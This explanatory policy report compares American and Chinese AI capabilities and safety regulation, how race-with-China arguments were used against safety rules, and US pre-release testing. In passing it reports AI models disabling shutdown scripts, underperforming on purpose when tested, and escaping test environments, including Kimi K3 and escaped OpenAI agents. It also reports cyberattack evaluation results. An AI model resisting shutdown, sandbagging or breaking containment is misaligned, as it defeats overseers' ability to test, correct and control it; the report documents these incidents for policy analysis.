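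CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of test matters. CAISI used a method from exam scoring, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of success is *σ*(*θ* − *δ*), where *σ* converts the difference into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated the values that best fit the results and converted them to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than ten times as high.

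CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was eight months behind is more credible than DeepSeek's own tests, which suggested a gap of about two months. The two models were close on well-known public tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. The gap was wider on PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, where DeepSeek scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but not to a test they have never seen. CAISI's results call for some caution because it belongs to a government that wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond.

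The same disagreement arose in July 2026 over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had finished above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular text ranking while costing 40 per cent less. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at cyberattacks. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a test built from 41 real flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20 cases. Kimi K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so a model can be well behind the frontier and still be dangerous.

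American companies pulled further ahead in the autumn. As late as October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. By 8 December, according to Huxiu, no Chinese model was in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth. In January the gap on that index had been 4 points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, where Chinese models are weaker. New releases also contributed, as the best American score rose by seven points in little more than a month and the best Chinese score by one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

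A fair estimate for December 2026 is that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by six to nine months, and by more on long, autonomous tasks. This estimate excludes models that companies in either country have not released.

Chinese developers may also be losing their price advantage, which matters more for a strategy of widespread use. In the spring, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. By December, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher.

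### Rules on political content and rules on dangerous abilities

Graylin argues that China regulates AI more than the United States or Europe does. This is roughly true if one counts binding rules already in force, but the oldest and strictest of them were not written to prevent catastrophes.

Since 2023, companies have had to register generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering them to the public. Graylin says the regulator has checked 700 or 800 models, looking at both safety and "their propaganda, their messaging". The rules require output to respect "core socialist values". Probably as a result, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic when CAISI tested it. Such political checks protect the Communist Party from its own citizens, but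 a model could pass them and still be able to help someone break into a power station. The registration rules also do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research.

Other rules address harm to consumers. Companies must label AI-generated content, mainly to prevent deepfakes and other deception. Graylin also mentions rules against addictive content and against AI companions that act as girlfriends or boyfriends, and says that developers are liable for harm their models cause. Such liability gives companies a reason to guard against risks that regulators haven't anticipated.

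China addresses dangerous AI abilities and loss of control mainly in guidance. The standards committee TC260, which works under the internet regulator, has published three versions of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in September 2024, 2025 and 2026. Loss of control has been in the framework since the first version, although Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) presents it as an addition to the third. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the 2024 text said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version, Framework 2.0, added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of its principles.

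Framework 3.0 relies more on past incidents. The committee cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems. An appendix covers managing the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that research institutes and companies helped write the framework, so these concerns have some standing in industry as well as in government.

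The framework is guidance, however, and the committee calls innovation the first priority. It calls for research on catastrophic risks, towards principles that everyone could accept. The internet regulator went a little further in May 2026, when it and other bodies issued guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines call for developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and they reserve final decisions for the user. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

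China may adopt stronger rules. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research on a broader AI law. Thorbecke reports that officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the technology's full life cycle. For now, Chinese companies have firmer obligations to control the content their models produce than to prevent the models from helping someone cause harm.

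Abroad, China presents AI safety as a matter for all countries. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan called for international cooperation and appeared in July 2025, within days of the American plan to win the race. In September 2026, Beijing said that no single country or company could solve the problem alone and backed a framework led by the United Nations, according to Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026). China gives up little by taking this position, since a country in second place gains from rules that bind the leader. But its frameworks at home describe the same risks, so its concern is probably at least partly sincere.

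### What companies disclose

Chinese developers have published very little about the risks of their models. According to an analysis Thorbecke cites, developers had published a safety report for only 3.6 per cent (about 31) of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026.

Their safeguards have been weak too. When British and American testers asked Kimi K3 to write cyberattacks in July, its safeguards did not stop it from trying. In August, according to The Straits Times, the model got past the limits of a British testing environment.

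Several companies changed their practice in the following months:

- Tencent announced its Hy4 model in early November and promised system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks (Tencent (2026) made the promise in its launch statement). Thorbecke reports that the result ran to 81 pages and included independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
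- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
- Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Zhipu carried out security reviews before releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and did not release the parameters of the more powerful version.

Some of these steps suit open-weight models particularly well. Anyone who downloads such a model can remove its refusals of dangerous requests, and the developer can't fix every copy, as the TC260 committee acknowledges. It is harder to add knowledge that the model never had. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful for cyberattacks. But defenders lose the same abilities. According to The Straits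 Times, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said it had used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 to investigate a July break-in by escaped OpenAI agents, after finding more tightly restricted American models less useful for the work.

These measures are only weeks or months old, and Thorbecke, a columnist who welcomes them, doubts they will be enough. A company can also publish a long safety report on a model it would have released regardless of the findings. It is more telling when a company gives something up, as Moonshot did by reducing its model's cyber abilities and Alibaba did by keeping its strongest model closed, though Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons.

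### America as the threat

Chinese officials describe American AI much as American officials describe Chinese AI. On 13 September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Framework 3.0, published the next day, lists the export controls of "individual countries" as a risk to AI safety because they could cut China off from chips and software. The committee also criticises closed models for having safety mechanisms that outsiders cannot inspect, a description that fits the leading American products. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) states in its headline that each country sees the other as the problem.

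These fears have some basis. In British and American tests, the best American models were far better than Kimi K3 at breaking into computer systems, and the United States restricts China's supply of chips. The American fear of Chinese AI also has a basis, so each government can point to real actions by the other when it asks for more money or more secrecy, as in Jervis's security dilemma.

The American framing of AI as a race could make it harder for people in Beijing to argue for caution. An official who proposed slowing down would have to explain why China should do so while behind a rival whose official goal was "dominance." The response to Dario Amodei's September call for a worldwide slowdown, which he said would need China's cooperation, fits this account. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American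 companies, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Su described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. Global Times, a state newspaper, dismissed Anthropic's proposal as a Cold War tactic.

Beijing might have refused in any case. A freeze would have preserved the American lead, and the proposal came from a company that lobbies for tighter limits on China's chips. The effect of hostile language is hard to separate from that of hostile policy, or from a second-place country's ordinary reluctance to stop.

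American talk of winning has not visibly weakened China's domestic safety policy. The first framework mentioned loss of control in 2024. In September 2025, two months after Washington announced its plan for dominance, TC260 published a second version that covered the danger at greater length. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese policy became more cautious during the years when American talk of a race was most intense, though it might have been stricter still in a calmer world.

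Thorbecke argues that even Chinese officials who publicly dismiss fears of extinction as American scaremongering have little reason to tolerate machines that could threaten the Communist Party's grip on power. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said that making self-improving AI safe will require international cooperation. Some people in China are worried about AI, even though China refused to slow down on American terms in September 2026 and some Americans say it never will.

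## How has the race argument been used against safety rules?

Since 2024, American opponents of AI safety rules have often argued that such rules would let China take the lead. They have used this argument against a California bill, President Biden's executive order on AI, state laws in general and, in September 2026, a slowdown that several leading developers wanted. They won some of these disputes and lost others, and the officials who decided them sometimes gave reasons unrelated to China.

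### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. The bill would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and to have a way to turn such models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held developers liable if a model they controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

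OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that a clear federal framework would help America keep its advantage "against countries like China", while a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. He also thought federal agencies were better equipped than a state to handle chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Kwon did not oppose all regulation, and he supported both Biden's executive order and a bill to give the federal AI Safety Institute congressional backing. But Congress had not passed an alternative to SB 1047, so waiting for federal rules meant having none for the time being.

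Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision" of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), his office named two supporters who had spent their careers in national security: Jack Shanahan, a general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence.

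Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) did not mention China. Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings. He also worried that it would curtail innovation. But he rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, a view close to OpenAI's main argument. Business lobbyists did not mention China either. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) asked for a veto on behalf of small businesses and open-source developers. Rivalry with China may have come up in private, but the public evidence suggests it played a small part in the bill's defeat.

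### Biden's order and Vance's speech in Paris

According to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025), Biden's 2023 executive order required leading developers to share safety test results with the federal government and led to the creation of the AI Safety Institute. Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to the White House on 20 January 2025.

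He had promised to do so for more than a year, mostly on free speech grounds. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him telling a December rally in Iowa that he would cancel the order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. According to Fortune (2024), the Republican platform of July 2024 said the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. China also came up that year, as the Washington Examiner mentions critics who thought the order put American dominance at risk, but China was not the reason the platform gave.

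Three days after the repeal, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI free from ideological bias. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with this policy. The order does not name China, though the goal of dominance implies a rival.

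A week after Trump repealed Biden's executive order, David Sacks claimed that DeepSeek's R1 had proved Trump right. Sacks complained that Biden had restrained American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", adding "Obviously not", according to Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*. But Trump had promised the repeal more than a year before R1's release, so R1 cannot have prompted that promise. Sacks was only partly right about China, which already required security assessments of public AI services. His point was stronger if he meant tests for dangerous abilities.

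Vice President J.D. Vance presented the administration's position at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He argued that strict rules could kill a young industry, burden small firms with legal costs and restrict free speech. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors.

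Vance warned about "authoritarian regimes" when he promised to protect American chips and AI from theft and urged allies not to buy cheap, subsidised technology, such as 5G equipment, from those regimes. His case against regulation did not depend on these warnings. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, is the fullest critique of the race argument against regulation, and it nevertheless cites the speech as evidence that national security is central to that argument.

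### The attempt to stop state laws

Supporters of deregulation used the race with China as an argument much more in 2025, when Congress considered stopping the states from regulating AI. OpenAI told the White House in March that state laws could weaken America's economy and national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group, who called the moratorium "important in the race against China", and advertisements that warned "we can't let China get the upper hand".

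The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and Trump's advisers Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Many Republicans opposed it. Republican senators who broke with their party feared that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also opposed it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

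Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, at first agreed with Ted Cruz on a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including protections for children. She then decided the wording still had problems, and the deal collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment that Blackburn had sponsored with the Democrat Maria Cantwell. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell as saying that Congress "can't just run over good state consumer protection laws".

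Cruz blamed the defeat on people and groups that he said "hated the moratorium", including China, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He did not mention the Republican governors. The lopsided vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once he had lost. Even so, its supporters could not keep enough of their own party's votes, despite having a Republican Congress, the White House's advisers, the largest technology companies and the argument about China. After the vote, Daniel Castro, who directs a technology think tank, repeated that argument to StateScoop, saying America could not win its race with countries like China if it shackled its companies with conflicting state rules.

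Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered onerous. In the order, he again justified this by the need to win a race against America's adversaries. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, so the laws remained in force unless a court or Congress overrode them.

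### The dispute over slowing down

By September 2026, some of the strongest calls for restraint came from the AI industry. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day because he wanted to keep America ahead of China, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He said the government could "put guardrails" on AI but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces".

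Congressional leaders disagreed about how much weight to give the rivalry. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security. He proposed bringing industry leaders together. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate action to slow development. Neither gave details of a law.

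Amodei had said that his proposed slowdown would need China's cooperation, so Trump's answer fits it less well than it would fit a proposal for America to slow down alone. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his fears about AI, also hoped for a mutual slowdown, in which people building the technology in China would see the same dangers. Trump had reason to doubt that Beijing would agree, given the Chinese reaction that month, but he did not use the proposal to find out. Later that month he told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" the technology, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

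Sacks instead told Amodei and the others that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree among themselves not to build it. This is a fair challenge to executives who ask governments to restrain them while they keep building, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument about China, because a voluntary halt by the leading American companies would reduce America's lead as much as a compulsory one. By late September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as lonely in insisting that AI must accelerate without government ground rules.

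### The argument at its strongest

A good argument against safety rules is that they could shrink America's already short lead. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by roughly six to nine months, so a government review that delayed each American model by six months could erase most of that lead. American rules would not bind Chinese developers, who could keep working while their competitors waited.

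American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy founded by Robert O'Brien, national security adviser in Trump's first term, argues that America is already slow to build, with companies waiting years for permits for data centres and power lines. The firm fears that further rules on training models, or rules that differ by state, would stifle innovation. It also warns that American soldiers and intelligence analysts would have to use weaker tools if limits on training data applied to American developers but not Chinese ones. If Beijing then persuaded other countries to adopt its chips and models, it could shape the networks and standards they depend on.

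A Chinese lead could also be worse for safety and freedom. Chinese developers have published safety reports for only a small share of their models, and their government requires AI to respect the Communist Party's values. If American rules gave China the lead, the world's most capable models might have fewer safeguards than if America had passed no rules. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

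In this version of the argument, a country can lose by regulating alone, even if every country would gain by regulating together. This does not depend on superintelligence or on the race having a finish line.

Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and describes it as a bet that a country can win first and fix the problems later. Many critics of race framing argue that countries should cooperate, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* instead examines whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise. The bet succeeds only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty development removes. Abiri rejects all three premises, though the evidence against them is uneven.

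### Whether a lead lasts

Abiri relies here on Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on a mathematics test. America meanwhile had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment.

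The article attributes this convergence to the spread of knowledge. Developers publish research and release open models, and researchers take their skills with them when they change jobs. Followers can also reach a given level for a fraction of what the leader paid. Matching the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and about $450,000 two years later.

The figures for 2026 support only part of this argument. Chinese developers still match American models within months, but the American lead grew during the year. Tests such as MMLU measured that lead poorly because both countries' models had nearly mastered them. Abiri writes of advantages that "evaporate in months", which is true of any one model. But a country that stays eight months ahead for years has a lasting advantage, even though rivals eventually match everything it builds.

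Even with this correction, the plan to win first and add safety rules later does not work. If America can keep its lead only by continually releasing something better, it never reaches a point where it has won and can safely introduce the rules it put off, so the temporary sacrifice becomes permanent. The exception would be if AI rapidly improved itself, as believers in the dominance doctrine expect, but then the leader would have little time to test what it was building.

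### How much rules slow developers

The second premise is where Abiri claims too much. The article argues that well-designed regulation often speeds innovation up, and draws its evidence from many industries:

- Financial firms that tested products under a British regulator's supervision, in what is called a regulatory sandbox, got them authorised 40 per cent faster than usual.
- A review of 58 international studies found that environmental rules tend to encourage innovation, and California's mandate for zero-emission cars helped to create Tesla.
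- The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in the decade to 2022.
- IBM cut the time it needed to clear data for use in AI by more than half after adopting common standards for recording where data comes from.

These examples show that some rules place little burden on firms and that regulators can become faster, but few apply directly to frontier AI. IBM was describing its own internal practices, not a law. Firms that enter a sandbox may already have been more promising than others. The article presents a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors wanted clearer rules as early evidence from AI regulation, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. The drug example even supports the opposing argument, since a review of 9.9 months would be longer than America's whole lead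 in AI.

Abiri notes that the Chinese search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for about six months while regulators assessed it. This contradicts Americans who imagine that Chinese developers face no rules, but it is also a clear example of a rule slowing a developer down. Abiri adds that later Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once regulators had standardised the paperwork, so the length of the delay depends a great deal on how a government runs its reviews.

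How much harm a delay does also depends on whether China slows down. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China* compares America to a speedboat and China to the water skier it pulls, who slows when the boat does. Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attributes this to their limited computing power.

Suppose the American lead is *L* months, a rule delays each American release by *d* months, and a share *f* of that delay passes on to Chinese developers. The new lead is then *L* − *d*(1 − *f*). The following table uses a lead of eight months and illustrative delays.

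| Delay to each American release | China not slowed (*f* = 0) | China slowed half as much (*f* = 0.5) | China slowed equally (*f* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months ahead | 7.5 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| 3 months | 5 months ahead | 6.5 months ahead | 8 months ahead |
| 10 months | 2 months behind | 3 months ahead | 8 months ahead |

The value of *f* is unknown but probably between the extremes, because Chinese companies also do original research. *f* would fall during a long American pause, since Chinese companies that had caught up would have nothing left to copy. The table also assumes that developers keep working on their next model while regulators review the last one, so the lead shrinks once and then holds steady. A rule that slowed the research itself would shrink the lead further every year.

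By this reckoning, the argument about China has some force against long reviews before release but very little against a duty to publish safety plans or report accidents. California has had such a duty since January 2026, and the American lead grew during that year. The lead might have grown even more without the law, but if modest rules severely hindered developers, it should not have grown.

American Global Strategies worries about overregulation, but most of the obstacles it describes have little to do with AI safety, such as slow permits, scarce electricity, too few skilled immigrants and the national debt. A government that wanted to protect its lead could deal with those first. It would gain more time by approving a power line a year sooner than by exempting a developer from writing a safety report.

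### Speed and national security

On the third premise, Abiri takes a timetable of AI dangers from Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony and asks at each stage whether deregulation would help. The near-term dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023, for example, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Abiri recommends labels that record where an image came from, disclosure of how social media platforms choose what to promote, and legal liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. All of these depend on regulation. In the medium term, AI could give small groups some of the expertise needed to make biological weapons, and governments would want to test models and screen DNA orders. The long-term danger is losing control of AGI.

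America's adversaries can evidently use American models as well as compete with them, so a more capable model with weak safeguards could strengthen the countries that America is trying to stay ahead of. The best support for this part of the article came after it was written. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that foreign actors, some of them in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and weapons development. It described five cases in which users' work could have supported biological weapons. Google reported that groups linked to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran had tried to misuse Gemini.

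But the companies found this misuse through their own monitoring. The disclosures show that safeguards are valuable, but supporters of a law would still have to show that it could improve on what careful developers already do. Its clearest benefit would be to hold careless developers to the same standard. Abiri also passes over some limits of American law. A Russian propaganda unit that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can ignore American labelling rules, although requiring platforms to detect and disclose fakes might still limit the damage.

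The article also goes too far in concluding that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of AGI that nobody can control. That would follow only if developers never took effective precautions unless the law required them. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that removing safeguards against misuse harms security in ways that supporters of the race argument seldom consider. Only some rules could be justified on national security grounds.

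### How much the framing matters

Talk of a race with China has not stopped California and New York from adopting safety rules. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. That December, within weeks of Trump's order against state laws, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, which has similar requirements.

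Illinois legislators then took up a similar bill, SB 315, which would require safety reports from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it during the week of Trump's 2026 summit in China, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 because it wanted national rules rather than a patchwork of state laws. Now Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, welcomed what he called "reverse federalism", in which enough large states pass matching laws to create a national standard. The rivalry with China continued, but the bills now required less and resembled each other more, and the companies had concluded that Congress was unlikely to pass a national law soon.

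The companies' support for some rules means that industry interest, rather than the race with China, could plausibly explain the whole pattern. Rules failed in 2024 when OpenAI and the Chamber of Commerce opposed them, and advanced in 2026 when OpenAI and Anthropic found them tolerable. At the time, political groups aligned with each of those two companies were spending millions of dollars on candidates. But industry interest does not explain why the moratorium failed, since Microsoft and Meta strongly wanted it. Opposition from state governments and worries about children and deepfakes mattered more to Republican senators than the companies' wishes or China.

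A general dislike of regulation explains some decisions better than the race with China does. Trump promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI as a matter of free speech, and Vance attacked European rules on privacy and social media in the same speech as rules on AI safety. Arbel and Tokson mention that the administration's AI Action Plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. Beating China does not require any of that. American Global Strategies wants a "big bang" of deregulation across all industry, not only AI. People with these views would probably have opposed most AI rules even if China had no AI companies.

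Politicians who want to stay ahead of China disagree about whether safety rules endanger that goal, and some support such rules. At the Democratic convention in August 2024, Kamala Harris promised that "America, not China" would win the competition for the century, while her party's platform called for AI regulation, according to GZERO Media. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and said she wanted a national framework to accelerate American leadership in AI. Security worries have also led the government to test models through CAISI before their release.

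The race argument most plausibly made a difference in September 2026, when Trump refused to slow down AI development. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said they favoured slowing down, so he was not just doing what the leading developers asked. Regulation was also popular. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China* cites polling in which about eight in ten Americans, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported more of it. A University of Pennsylvania poll reported by Axios found that only 17 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade. Trump's main public reason for refusing was China. He may also have had the economy in mind, since he had kept supporting data centres after many politicians in both parties had turned against them.

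Polls on whether people want more regulation reveal little about the effect of race framing, because most people who say yes have not had to weigh regulation against a warning about China. A survey experiment could measure the effect directly by describing the same safety rule to everyone, adding the warning for a randomly chosen half, and comparing support between the two halves. Researchers could then vary the rule, from a duty to publish safety plans to a six-month review before release. If voters care how much of the lead over China a rule would use up, the warning should reduce support for the six-month review much more than support for publishing safety plans.

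Even a large effect on voters would not explain what happened in Washington, where a few hundred officials make the decisions and hear from lobbyists every week. Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers change their tone when he mentions China, which suggests that they may be more susceptible to the argument than the public, though he is not a neutral source. A better test would compare how the same legislators vote on rules that slow developers down and on rules that only require paperwork. The disputes so far fit that distinction fairly well, since states have passed reporting requirements and Trump has refused to slow down. But companies are also willing to accept reporting requirements, so it is impossible to tell from these cases whether fear of China or the industry's consent made the difference.

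## When has national security led to checks before release?

In August 2024, the US government made its first agreements to test frontier models before release, and presented the work as safety research. The Trump administration, which had promised to remove AI rules, later extended the testing to more companies on national security grounds. In June 2026, it forced two American models off the market.

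### From safety institute to standards centre

The AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), made the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute and the companies would study how to measure and reduce safety risks, and the institute planned to suggest improvements together with its British counterpart. The announcement mentioned no power to delay a release.

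Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the voluntary testing but was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

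CAISI now also compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for back doors in foreign models and tracks their adoption. Abroad, it represents the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, so the same office examines American AI companies and defends their interests.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quoted a statement that the institute's "core mission" would continue under the new name. Later events support parts of both views. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it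 announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit its new instructions. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. Lutnick had asked CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, but the new agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

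### Anthropic withholds Mythos

A month before CAISI announced those agreements, Anthropic decided on its own to keep Claude Mythos Preview from the public, having found that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had tested five million times without catching the problem. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn ordinary user access into complete control of a machine.

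Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers could get a similar tool. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use and said it would not release models of this kind widely until it had better ways to detect and block dangerous output. Anthropic gained good publicity from the announcement and planned to charge participants once the free use ran out, but it also gave up general sales of its strongest model.

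Anthropic held Mythos back although no law required it to. The company also described AI as a race, arguing that America and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Holding the model back was consistent with wanting a lead, because a lead gives defenders time to repair their systems before a rival has the same ability. Defenders had little time in this case, since open-weight models trailed closed ones by only a few months on narrow cyber tasks.

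### Trump calls off a signing

In April Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risks of Mythos (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models before release (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not have the power to block them. Tech Policy Press reports that others publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines.

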